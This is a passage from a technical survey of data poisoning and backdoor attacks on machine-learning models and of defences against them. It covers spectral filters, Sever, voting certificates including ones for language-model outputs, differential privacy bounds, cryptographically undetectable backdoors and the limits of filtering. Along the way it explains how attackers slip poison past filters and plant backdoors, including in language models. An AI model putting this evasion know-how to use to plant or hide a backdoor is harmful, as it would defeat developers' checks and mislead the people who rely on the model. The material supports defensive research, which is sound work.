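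An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid it only by doing little harm. Suppose the poisoned points all lie a distance s out in one direction. They move the mean by about εs and raise the variance in that direction by about εs². To keep the increase below ε log(1/ε), the attacker must keep s below √log(1/ε), which limits the shift to ε√log(1/ε). With 1% poison, the points can lie at most about 2.1 standard deviations out and move the mean by about 0.02 standard deviations. Spreading the points over several directions doesn't help, because to move the mean far in any direction, they must on average lie far out in that direction.

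The spectral filter and the sanitisation methods that Koh and colleagues defeated both remove data, but they use different criteria. The sanitisation methods score each point by how unusual it is, and a point can be harmful without being unusual. The spectral filter removes points only when some direction has enough excess variance to conceal a harmful shift in the mean. Otherwise, it can leave poisoned points in place because together they can't move the mean far.

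The guarantee above assumes that the defender knows the variance of the honest data in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues also handled Gaussian data with an unknown covariance, but their method then needs on the order of d²/ε² examples. With 10,000 features and 1% poison, that is about a trillion examples. If the defender can assume only an upper limit on the variance, the lasting error is again of order √ε, as in one dimension.

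Theorists have since extended these results beyond means. In *Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) gave the first near-optimal robust estimator for a family of statistics that includes means, covariances and higher-order relations among several features. Their error bounds do not depend directly on the number of features, and they hold even when the honest data has heavy tails. The estimator applies trimmed means along different directions. The theorem covers its accuracy but not the time needed to compute it.

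### Sever, a spectral filter for training

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem of training a classifier to that of computing a mean. Each training example has a gradient, which describes how its loss would change if the parameters changed slightly. Training normally stops where the average gradient is zero, because no small change to the parameters can then reduce the average loss.

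If poisoned examples pull the parameters away from where the honest data would put them, the honest gradients no longer average to zero, so the poisoned gradients must cancel them. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, the average poisoned gradient has to be 99 times as large as the average honest one and point the opposite way, which a spectral filter can detect.

Sever trains a model in the usual way and computes each example's gradient at the trained parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by the squared distance of its gradient from the average along that direction. It removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. The theoretical version repeats this until the filter removes nothing, while the experiments used a fixed number of rounds. Sever works with many kinds of model because it needs only their gradients.

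Sever's main theorem assumes that honest gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Under this assumption, Sever stops at parameters where the average honest gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. In convex problems, any point with a zero gradient is a global minimum, so the bound means the model is close to the best one. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, where a point with a small gradient may still be a poor model.

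Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on spam from the Enron email collection, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. They ran the attack algorithm of Koh and colleagues with 96 settings. Without poison, the error was 3%. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error across all the attacks was 7.34%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Those defences removed examples with high losses, large gradients or distant features, among other criteria. Sever also did best on drug-activity data, though by a smaller margin. With 10% poison, its mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data. Once the attack on the drug-activity data passed a certain size, most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they discarded honest examples and so increased the proportion of poisoned ones.

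With 3% poison in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Its error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but the other six succeeded by hiding some poisoned examples behind others. The model initially classified the hidden examples correctly, so their loss and gradient were zero and Sever did not remove them. After Sever removed the more obvious poison, the retrained model misclassified the hidden examples and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks. A filter that ran only once, before training, could not have used the scores from the retrained model.

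These tests included the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but the researchers did not design an attack method specifically against Sever. The spam attack already existed, and they designed the drug-data attack to fool the other defences. The defender also had some advantages that a real one would lack, because the number of examples to remove depended on the true value of ε and the researchers used clean data to choose a training setting.

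Efficient algorithms may not always reach the accuracy that is possible in principle. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies an attacker who corrupts only the values that a model should predict. It establishes both the best achievable error rates and computational hardness, so even this weaker attacker can make the problem difficult to solve in reasonable time.

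### When most of the data is false

Every method so far fails once the attacker controls half the data. If half the values cluster around 10 and half around 1,000, with the same spread, nothing in the data indicates which cluster is honest. With a larger share, the attacker can create many such clusters. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), if only a tenth of the data is honest, there can be ten widely separated clusters, any of which might be the honest one.

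In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) found that a learner can still narrow the answer down to a short list when only a fraction α = 1 − ε of the data is honest. The length of the list depends on α but not on the amount of data, and their algorithm guarantees that at least one answer on it is close to the truth. They explain that false data can't bias the answer much if it is similar to the honest data. If it is very different, the algorithm can separate it into its own cluster, which becomes another candidate on the list.

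When estimating a mean, the best candidate on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data and α is the fraction of data that is honest. If 10% of the data is honest, the total error across all features is roughly three standard deviations, even with thousands of features. That would be a poor estimate of a single number, but in 10,000 dimensions a typical honest point is 100 standard deviations from the centre, so the list is still quite informative.

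A developer can use a small amount of trustworthy data to choose one model from the list of candidates. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A few verified examples could therefore make a large and mostly false dataset useful, provided the developer knows where those examples came from. Provenance records can thus be useful even when they cover only a tiny part of the data.

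### Average error and rare triggers

All these guarantees concern average error on honest data. Kearns and Li define a classifier's error as the chance that it misclassifies an example drawn from the same distribution that produced the honest training data. They remark that a learner may "ignore" extremely unlikely examples, because these contribute negligible error.

A backdoor operates on just such examples. If a fraction q of honest inputs contain the trigger, the overall error is

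error = (1 − q) · (error without the trigger) + q · (error with the trigger)

Suppose the trigger is an odd phrase that occurs in one honest message in a million. Misclassifying every message that contains the phrase raises a spam filter's average error by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If the phrase never occurs in honest mail, the average doesn't change at all. The filter could meet a guarantee of at most 10% error, or even 0.1%, while the attack success rate was 100%. The trigger's rarity in honest mail doesn't limit the harm, because the attacker decides how often it appears once the model is in use.

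Sever's guarantee has the same gap, since it limits the average gradient over honest examples, which may never include the trigger. Its scoring rule can also miss a backdoor. Once a model has learned to respond to the trigger, it fits the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are small and their scores may be low. Sever might still remove some of them, but its theorem doesn't guarantee that. To rule out a backdoor, a defender needs a guarantee for each individual input, including inputs with the trigger, which is the kind of guarantee a certificate provides.

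## Guarantees for single predictions, and backdoors that cannot be detected

Two methods give guarantees for individual inputs, which limits on average error do not provide. Both change how the developer trains. One takes a vote among models trained on separate data, and the other adds noise to training.

### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificate for neural networks against an attacker who may add, remove or alter any training examples, up to a stated number. The method computes a number called a hash from each example and uses it to assign the example to one of, say, 250 parts. For images, the hash can be the sum of the pixel values. The developer trains one model on each part and, for a new input, returns the class with the most votes.

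The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts by their position in a file, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would shift all the others and could change all 250 parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

Adding or removing one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst about that vote, namely that the attacker can turn it into a vote for any class. The most efficient attack takes votes from the winner and gives them to the runner-up, so each change narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction survives r changes as long as n₁ − r is greater than n₂ + r. A fixed order of the classes settles ties. The certificate is

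r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner comes before the runner-up in that order and 1 if it comes after.

Suppose 180 of the 250 models vote for one class, 40 for another, and the remaining 30 for various other classes. Seventy changes could at most reduce the lead of 140 to a tie, with 110 votes each, so the prediction survives 70 changes, or 69 if the winner would lose a tie. An altered example counts as two changes because it disappears from one part and may reappear in another, so a certificate for 70 changes covers 70 added examples but only 35 altered ones.

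The developer can calculate this without clean data, because the votes come from the models at hand, which may already be poisoned. If the attacker made at most 70 changes, undoing them all would not change the prediction either, even for an input that contains a trigger. In that case, the poisoning had no effect on that prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too.

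The method greatly reduces accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
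| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | Below half even with no changes |

With 250 models, each learns from about 200 photographs, or 20 per class. An average image gets only about 88 correct votes, or 35%, so a vote of 180 to 40 would be unusually clear. Ordinary networks trained on the full dataset in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reached about 87% accuracy, though with a different network design. Training the 250 small models took only about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, but every prediction requires running all of them.

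Accuracy falls much less on easy tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 1,200 models trained on 50 images each reached 95.85% accuracy, and half the test images were safe against 448 changes to the training data. The protection depends on how many examples an accurate model needs. If it needs n, a dataset of N examples can supply N/n models, and the attacker has to corrupt about half of them. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal to within a constant factor. The same is true of finite aggregation, the successor method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which lets the models' training sets overlap.

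The developer can do much better against an attacker who can only flip labels. All the models can share features learned from the unlabeled images, so only the labels need to be divided among them. With 250 models, Levine and Feizi's defense reached 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for half the test images, tolerated 124 flipped training labels. But an attacker who could also alter the images might corrupt the shared features and therefore every model's vote.

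### Noise in training

Computer scientists designed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training data. Training includes random noise, so the same dataset can produce different models, and no single example may change the probabilities much. A privacy parameter, ε, sets the limit. (It has nothing to do with the corruption fraction, which has the same letter.) For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any outcome S,

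P(S after training on D′) ≤ e^ε · P(S after training on D)

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) studies this property as a defence against poisoning. The clean dataset can be turned into the poisoned one by changing the attacker's k examples one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of S by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). S can be any outcome, including "the filter accepts this spam message with this trigger".

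At a privacy parameter of 0.1, changing 10 examples multiplies the probability by at most e¹, or about 2.7. If clean training would produce a filter that accepts the message 1% of the time, the attacker can raise that to 2.7% at most. With 47 changes, the limit in this example passes 100% and so rules nothing out. With 250, the factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion. This is a serious weakness, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model in the study that Anand cites. Holding 250 changes to a factor of 2.7 would take a privacy parameter of 0.004, which requires much more noise.

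The 2019 paper tested the theory by attacking two standard private learners, one that adds noise to the learning objective and one that adds it to the trained parameters. As the theory predicts, such learners resist a few poisoned examples but fail against enough of them. The privacy guarantee has one advantage over voting in that it covers every possible input before the model goes into use, whereas a vote certifies only the inputs on which the models agree.

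*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) proposes a single framework for certifying models against poisoning and for differential privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to study guarantees against backdoors.

### Certificates for generated text

Language models are harder to certify than classifiers because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had all the models vote on each token before any of them continued. An attacker can't change a passage without first changing one of its tokens, so the token with the weakest certificate determines the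 certificate for the passage.

Requiring every token to stay the same is stricter than most users need. Ghitu and Wicker call that guarantee stability, and add a weaker one, validity, which only rules out a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 9 votes, "I" gets 8, "No" gets 3 and "Sure" gets none. A single changed vote could make "I" the winner, so the reply has almost no stability. But an attacker would have to change seven votes to make "Sure" win outright, because it must overtake both "Sorry" and "I".

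They tested validity on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small language model, 100 to each. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this training, so a strong certificate often applied to a wrong answer. Running the 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

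Guarantees for open-ended text were much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of three small models on human preferences between pairs of answers. Plain voting certified about the first six tokens as stable against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. A run-off between the leading candidates raised the certified length against one poisoned example to about eight tokens. For validity, the certified length was 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 against nine.

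Voting also provided protection that the certificates could not guarantee. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. However, that attack was not designed to defeat voting.

All these certificates cover only post-training data. The copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every copy's vote. A certificate for one prompt also doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added, which needs a separate vote. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

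### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that buys a finished model can't divide up the training data or add noise to training. It can only test the model, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing can fail completely. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

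The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The firm adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently. This requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check.

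The second construction is undetectable even under that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular kinds of simple network. One kind passes the input through many cosine functions with randomly chosen directions, then learns how to weight the results. The attacker draws the directions from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. If certain lattice problems are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with all the parameters and training data.

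The attacker in these constructions poisons no data. In the first, they edit the model. In the second, they run the agreed algorithm on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. A complete provenance record would therefore not reveal the backdoor. Proof that the firm had followed the training procedure would not reveal it either, unless the client also supplied or verified the random numbers. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged.

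Researchers have since looked for backdoors of this kind in deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports preliminary tests of four natural algorithms for finding the secret planted in a single layer's parameters. The results suggest that finding it would be extremely hard, though the attacker must choose the settings carefully, because a standard lattice algorithm recovers a secret that stands out too much.

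### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Filters face a different obstacle, which does not depend on cryptography. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of a dataset without assuming something about the data or the attack. For example, a spam classifier might learn that a certain company's footer appears only in legitimate mail. A spammer can then get past the classifier by copying the footer, just as if someone had planted it as a trigger.

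They demonstrated this by pasting hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while keeping the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify a photograph as a cat when they added a hat to it. They also found a trigger in the unaltered dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make the model classify the whole picture as "tennis ball". A filter that removed every such pattern would remove much of what the model needs to learn.

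The spectral filter avoids this problem by assuming that the defender knows how honest data varies, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Practical filters therefore rely on other assumptions, which an attacker can violate. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, which an adaptive attack can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger object, such as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but correctly labeled poisoned examples can.

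Khaddaj and colleagues argue that partition voting works well only if the features needed for accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare, and a training procedure that ignores 20 poisoned photographs of hats is likely to also ignore 20 genuine photographs of an unusual dog breed. The same problem affects any robust objective that limits the influence of small groups of examples, and it explains much of the accuracy that voting loses.

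Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. A successful trigger has little effect when the training set contains no poisoned examples and a large effect when it contains all of them, so its strength must be high at some point between the two. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

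To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack, and removed the 10% or 20% of examples that scored highest. Over eight attack settings, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one setting with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first because half the dataset already contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference. The method worked only after they trained on smaller subsets.

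### A game between attacker and defender

Instead of finding a backdoor in advance, a defender could wait and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible against an attacker who can alter the model directly. They defined a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean classifier f from a known class of functions.
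2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction q of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could arrange the two classifiers symmetrically, so that either might be the altered version of the other.

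The defender can win by labelling random inputs with the suspect model, training a new model on them, and checking whether the two models agree on the input in question. The suspect model behaves normally on almost all inputs, so a modest sample probably contains no altered answers, and the new model learns the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

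How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. The best defender's chance of losing is proportional to d · q, up to a maximum of one half. Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million. Each sample can then contain about 200,000 inputs, and the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 1.5%. If the attacker can change one answer in a thousand, the guarantee no longer holds, because a class with this VC dimension can contain a function that differs from f on only one of 1,000 equally likely inputs. VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee covers only extremely rare changes.

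This defence may take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class with an efficient learner. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can then scramble the altered program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether an input is its trigger.

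Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. If all inputs are equally likely, an exception that affects very few of them must come at the end of a long series of tests. The defender can therefore count the tests the tree applies to an input and reject the input if there are too many, without training anything.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

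*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor, comparing this to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see. The idea comes from an old method for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the results. All three answers are right at least about 55% of the time, so the most common result over many values of u is almost certainly correct. The user never asks the program for x + y directly, so a wrong answer on that input does no harm.

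A similar defense works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Each input in a pair, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs is probably accurate on both, even if a trigger in the suspicious input would make it answer wrongly there.

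But extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 features, the original model must be 2,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the answer the basic version guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues also found methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can recover a whole clean model.

These methods assume only that the suspect model has good average accuracy, which a defender can check with a small test set. However, they make strong assumptions about the correct answers, and few tasks that need a neural network have answers close to a linear function. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

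### What poisoned data alone can do

A defence that works against an attacker who controls the whole model also works against one who can only poison its data, provided the defence's other conditions hold. Impossibility results for the stronger attacker don't automatically apply to the weaker one, who may be unable to carry out the construction used in the proof.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Does it cover an attacker with only data? |
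|---|---|---|
| Voting certificates (Levine and Feizi, Ghitu and Wicker) | A limited number of training examples | Yes |
| Differential privacy bound | A limited number of training examples | Yes |
| Undetectable backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | The model or the random numbers used in training | No |
| Trigger or feature (Khaddaj and colleagues) | Part of the training data | Yes |
| Defence game (Christiano and colleagues) | The model, but not the choice of trigger | The defence does if the trigger is random; the impossibility result does not |
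| Removal without detection (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) | The whole model | Yes, if the correct answers have the required form |

The 2022 paper suggested that poisoned data would probably leave traces that spectral methods could find, but didn't prove it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved the related result that an attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

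The proof uses the training procedure that installs the rule. This procedure takes labeled examples and produces a model that recognises new triggers, so it is a way of learning the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers could run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the model's parameters only through those labels.

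Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used one of two rules. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models recognised the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's copies scored 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule behind them.

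The theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, so it excludes some clean-label attacks. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which a defender who has never seen an attack lacks. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts reached the 10,000-example limit without succeeding.

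## The argument for a robust objective over a separate filter

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Some researchers think training on suspect data should work in a similar way. Instead of relying on a filter to recognise poisoned examples, the developer would use a robust objective. Their argument has three premises:

1. A filter selects examples by how they look, but the harm an example does depends on what the learner does with it.
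2. An attacker who knows the filter's rule can write poisoned examples that satisfy it.
3. Poison that passes the filter enters ordinary training, which puts no limit on its influence. A robust objective limits the influence of poison whether or not anyone has recognised it.

If all three are true, a developer should build the protection into the learner's objective and treat a filter as an extra at most. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) takes roughly this view and describes common filters as "easily broken". *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) also favours robust training, though it concedes that this reduces accuracy because it departs from settings developers have tuned for accuracy. Koh and colleagues call provable security against a well-defined attacker the "gold standard".

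### Appearance and harm

The usual argument for filtering, as Cinà and colleagues put it, is that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to be effective. But they may differ mainly in how the learner responds to them, which a filter based on the data alone can't measure.

Poison designed to be inconspicuous gets past such filters. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 of the images (4%) poisoned. When the filter discarded 500 images, 248 of them were poisoned, while picking at random would have removed about 200. The other 1,752 stayed in the training set. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on text for post-training. Most configurations detected no poisoned examples, because the poison resembled ordinary, relevant training text.

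Koh and colleagues doubt that better detectors would solve the problem. Even a perfect model of honest data has to accept examples that honest people could have produced, and an attacker can choose many such examples that all shift the trained model in the same direction.

### A boundary the attacker can stay within

A filter's rule tells the attacker what to avoid, but it also restricts the attacker, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated by how much. They treated a filter as a region of allowed examples. For an attacker who stays inside the region, the loss after training is at most about the smallest value, over all models θ, of

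L_clean(θ) + ε · (largest loss of any allowed example under θ)

Suppose a model has a clean loss of 0.1 and the attacker adds 3% poison. If the worst example the filter allows has a loss of 2, the bound is 0.16. If it has a loss of 20, the bound is 0.70. A filter that accepts only a small enough region therefore limits the influence of the poison it misses, so the third premise is too strong. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes little important clean data.

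The size of the region depends on the task. Steinhardt and colleagues first studied an idealised filter that used the true average of each class and discarded examples far from it. On two image tasks, including distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified error rates of at most 7% and 10% even with 30% poison. On film reviews, which have far more features, many of them irrelevant, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

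A real filter has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the researchers could still certify the defense on both image tasks. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the averages, which also shifted the filter's boundary, and the error on the digits reached 40%.

### Limiting a bad teacher's influence

Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, designed a learning algorithm that reduces the influence of bad sources without being told which they are. They call whoever labels an example its teacher. A search engine learns from its users' clicks, so its users are teachers, and a marketer may pose as many users to promote a page. The training data identifies the teacher who labeled each example, but several teachers don't need to label the same example.

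The method modifies the support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the margin loss max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx) plus a penalty on large parameters. Its parameters are a weighted sum of the m training examples, with each weight α between 0 and 1/m. An example the classifier gets right by a comfortable margin has weight zero, and one it gets wrong has the maximum weight.

This gives a liar extra influence. A good classifier disagrees with many of a lying teacher's labels, so that teacher's examples have unusually high weights. Dekel and Shamir therefore added a limit for every teacher t:

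average α of t's examples ≤ average α of all examples + c / (m · √nₜ)

Here nₜ is the number of examples that teacher t labeled, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The last term allows for chance differences between teachers, which are larger when a teacher has few examples. Adding the limit is equivalent to changing the loss so that it requires a smaller margin on the examples of a teacher who reaches the limit, and a larger margin on everyone else's. The false labels then have less influence on the classifier.

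The proof assumes that most of the data comes from good teachers, that examples are assigned to teachers at random, and that bad teachers don't know the good teachers' examples. If 40 teachers, a quarter of them malicious, label equal shares of 1,000 examples, setting c to 3 gives at least a 93% chance that the limit affects no good teacher.

Dekel and Shamir tested the learner on six tasks of sorting Reuters news articles by subject. They divided the articles at random among 100 teachers and reversed all the labels given by between 5 and 40 of those teachers. They then measured how far the learner's error rose above that of a classifier trained on correct labels. With the largest numbers of bad teachers, the increase on three of the tasks was only 20% of the increase for an ordinary support vector machine.

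The attack was simple, and the researchers thought a more harmful one probably existed. They measured only average error, so the results don't show that the limit would stop a backdoor. In another test, each teacher labeled a single topic, so honest teachers' examples differed too. A second version of the learner, which has no proof, usually still beat the ordinary one, but its advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false.

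### What filters have in their favour

A filter takes little compute, since it runs once before training, whereas Levine and Feizi's vote has to run all 250 models for each prediction. The same filtered dataset can also serve any learner, while Dekel and Shamir's limit applies to only one kind of classifier. This matters to dataset publishers, who can clean their data but can't decide how other people train on it.

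A developer can also read the examples a filter discards and restore any removed by mistake. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that combines several media, reports how much clean data the filter removes and tests it on datasets without poison. The paper acknowledges that a filter may discard legitimate examples from some sources more than others, and warns against treating removal as proof of malice.

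*Deep Ignorance* (2025) defends filtering language models' pretraining data. Its filter greatly reduced what a model learned about topics related to biological threats, preserved general knowledge, and performed competitively with safeguards added after training. However, the filter screened for a known subject. Poisoned data may have no recognisable subject, and an attacker may have written it to pass the filter.

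Supporters of filtering can also reply that a robust objective relies on assumptions too, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue of partition voting. It limits the harm from unrecognised poison only while those assumptions hold. Dekel and Shamir's method needs most of the data to be good, and Sever needs the gradients of clean examples not to vary too much.

Some apparently robust training methods also fail against planned attacks. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters, which reduces the effect of any single example, can make poisoning more harmful. The restricted model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned data, so its accuracy on clean data suffers. Capping large losses doesn't reliably help either, because coordinated poison often has a lower loss than clean data, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out.

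*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the attacker trains a language model to refuse certain requests by poisoning 1% of its 10,000 training examples. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, so about 1% of the remaining data was still poisoned. Refusals are easy to learn, which keeps their loss low. This is a problem for filtering by loss, and equally for a robust objective that trims high-loss examples during training.

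### Rare data that looks like poison

Limiting the influence of small groups also limits what a model can learn from honest minorities. Suppose a mail provider has 10,000 training messages: 9,800 ordinary English messages, 100 legitimate messages in Welsh, and 100 poisoned messages that contain an odd phrase and that the attacker has marked as legitimate. An anomaly detector gives the Welsh and the poisoned messages the same scores.

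No threshold removes the poisoned messages and keeps the Welsh ones. If the provider discards the most unusual 2% of messages, it removes both groups. That eliminates the backdoor, but the classifier then has no Welsh mail to train on and may send all of it to the junk folder. If the provider discards only 1%, about 50 messages from each group remain.

Suppose the provider instead keeps all the messages and takes a vote among 250 models trained on separate parts of the data. Each message is used to train only one model, so at least 150 models are trained without any poisoned messages, and at least 150 without any Welsh ones. If models treat unfamiliar text as spam, the vote marks messages containing the attacker's phrase as spam without anyone having to recognise the poison. For the same reason, it also marks every message in Welsh as spam, including the honest ones.

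Whether poison affects the learner differently from correctly labeled Welsh mail depends on the attacker's aim. Poison meant to lower overall accuracy has to pull the parameters away from values that suit the ordinary mail, and a method such as Sever can detect that pull. Correctly labeled Welsh mail doesn't have to pull them away, but neither does a backdoor, so Sever can miss one.

Provenance can separate the poison from the legitimate Welsh messages. If the Welsh messages come from 60 accounts and the poison from two, a limit of two messages per account leaves four poisoned messages and most of the Welsh mail. The attacker can respond by opening 50 accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks new accounts.

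*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes a similar conflict in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. The attacker labeled photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. An honest client had 588 correctly labeled photographs of another airline's planes. The standard dataset contained neither airline's planes. The server used a rule called Krum, which favours updates close to the others. Krum rejected updates from both the attacker and the honest client, and the model did poorly on the honest client's planes. Without Krum, the model learned from the honest client but also acquired the backdoor.

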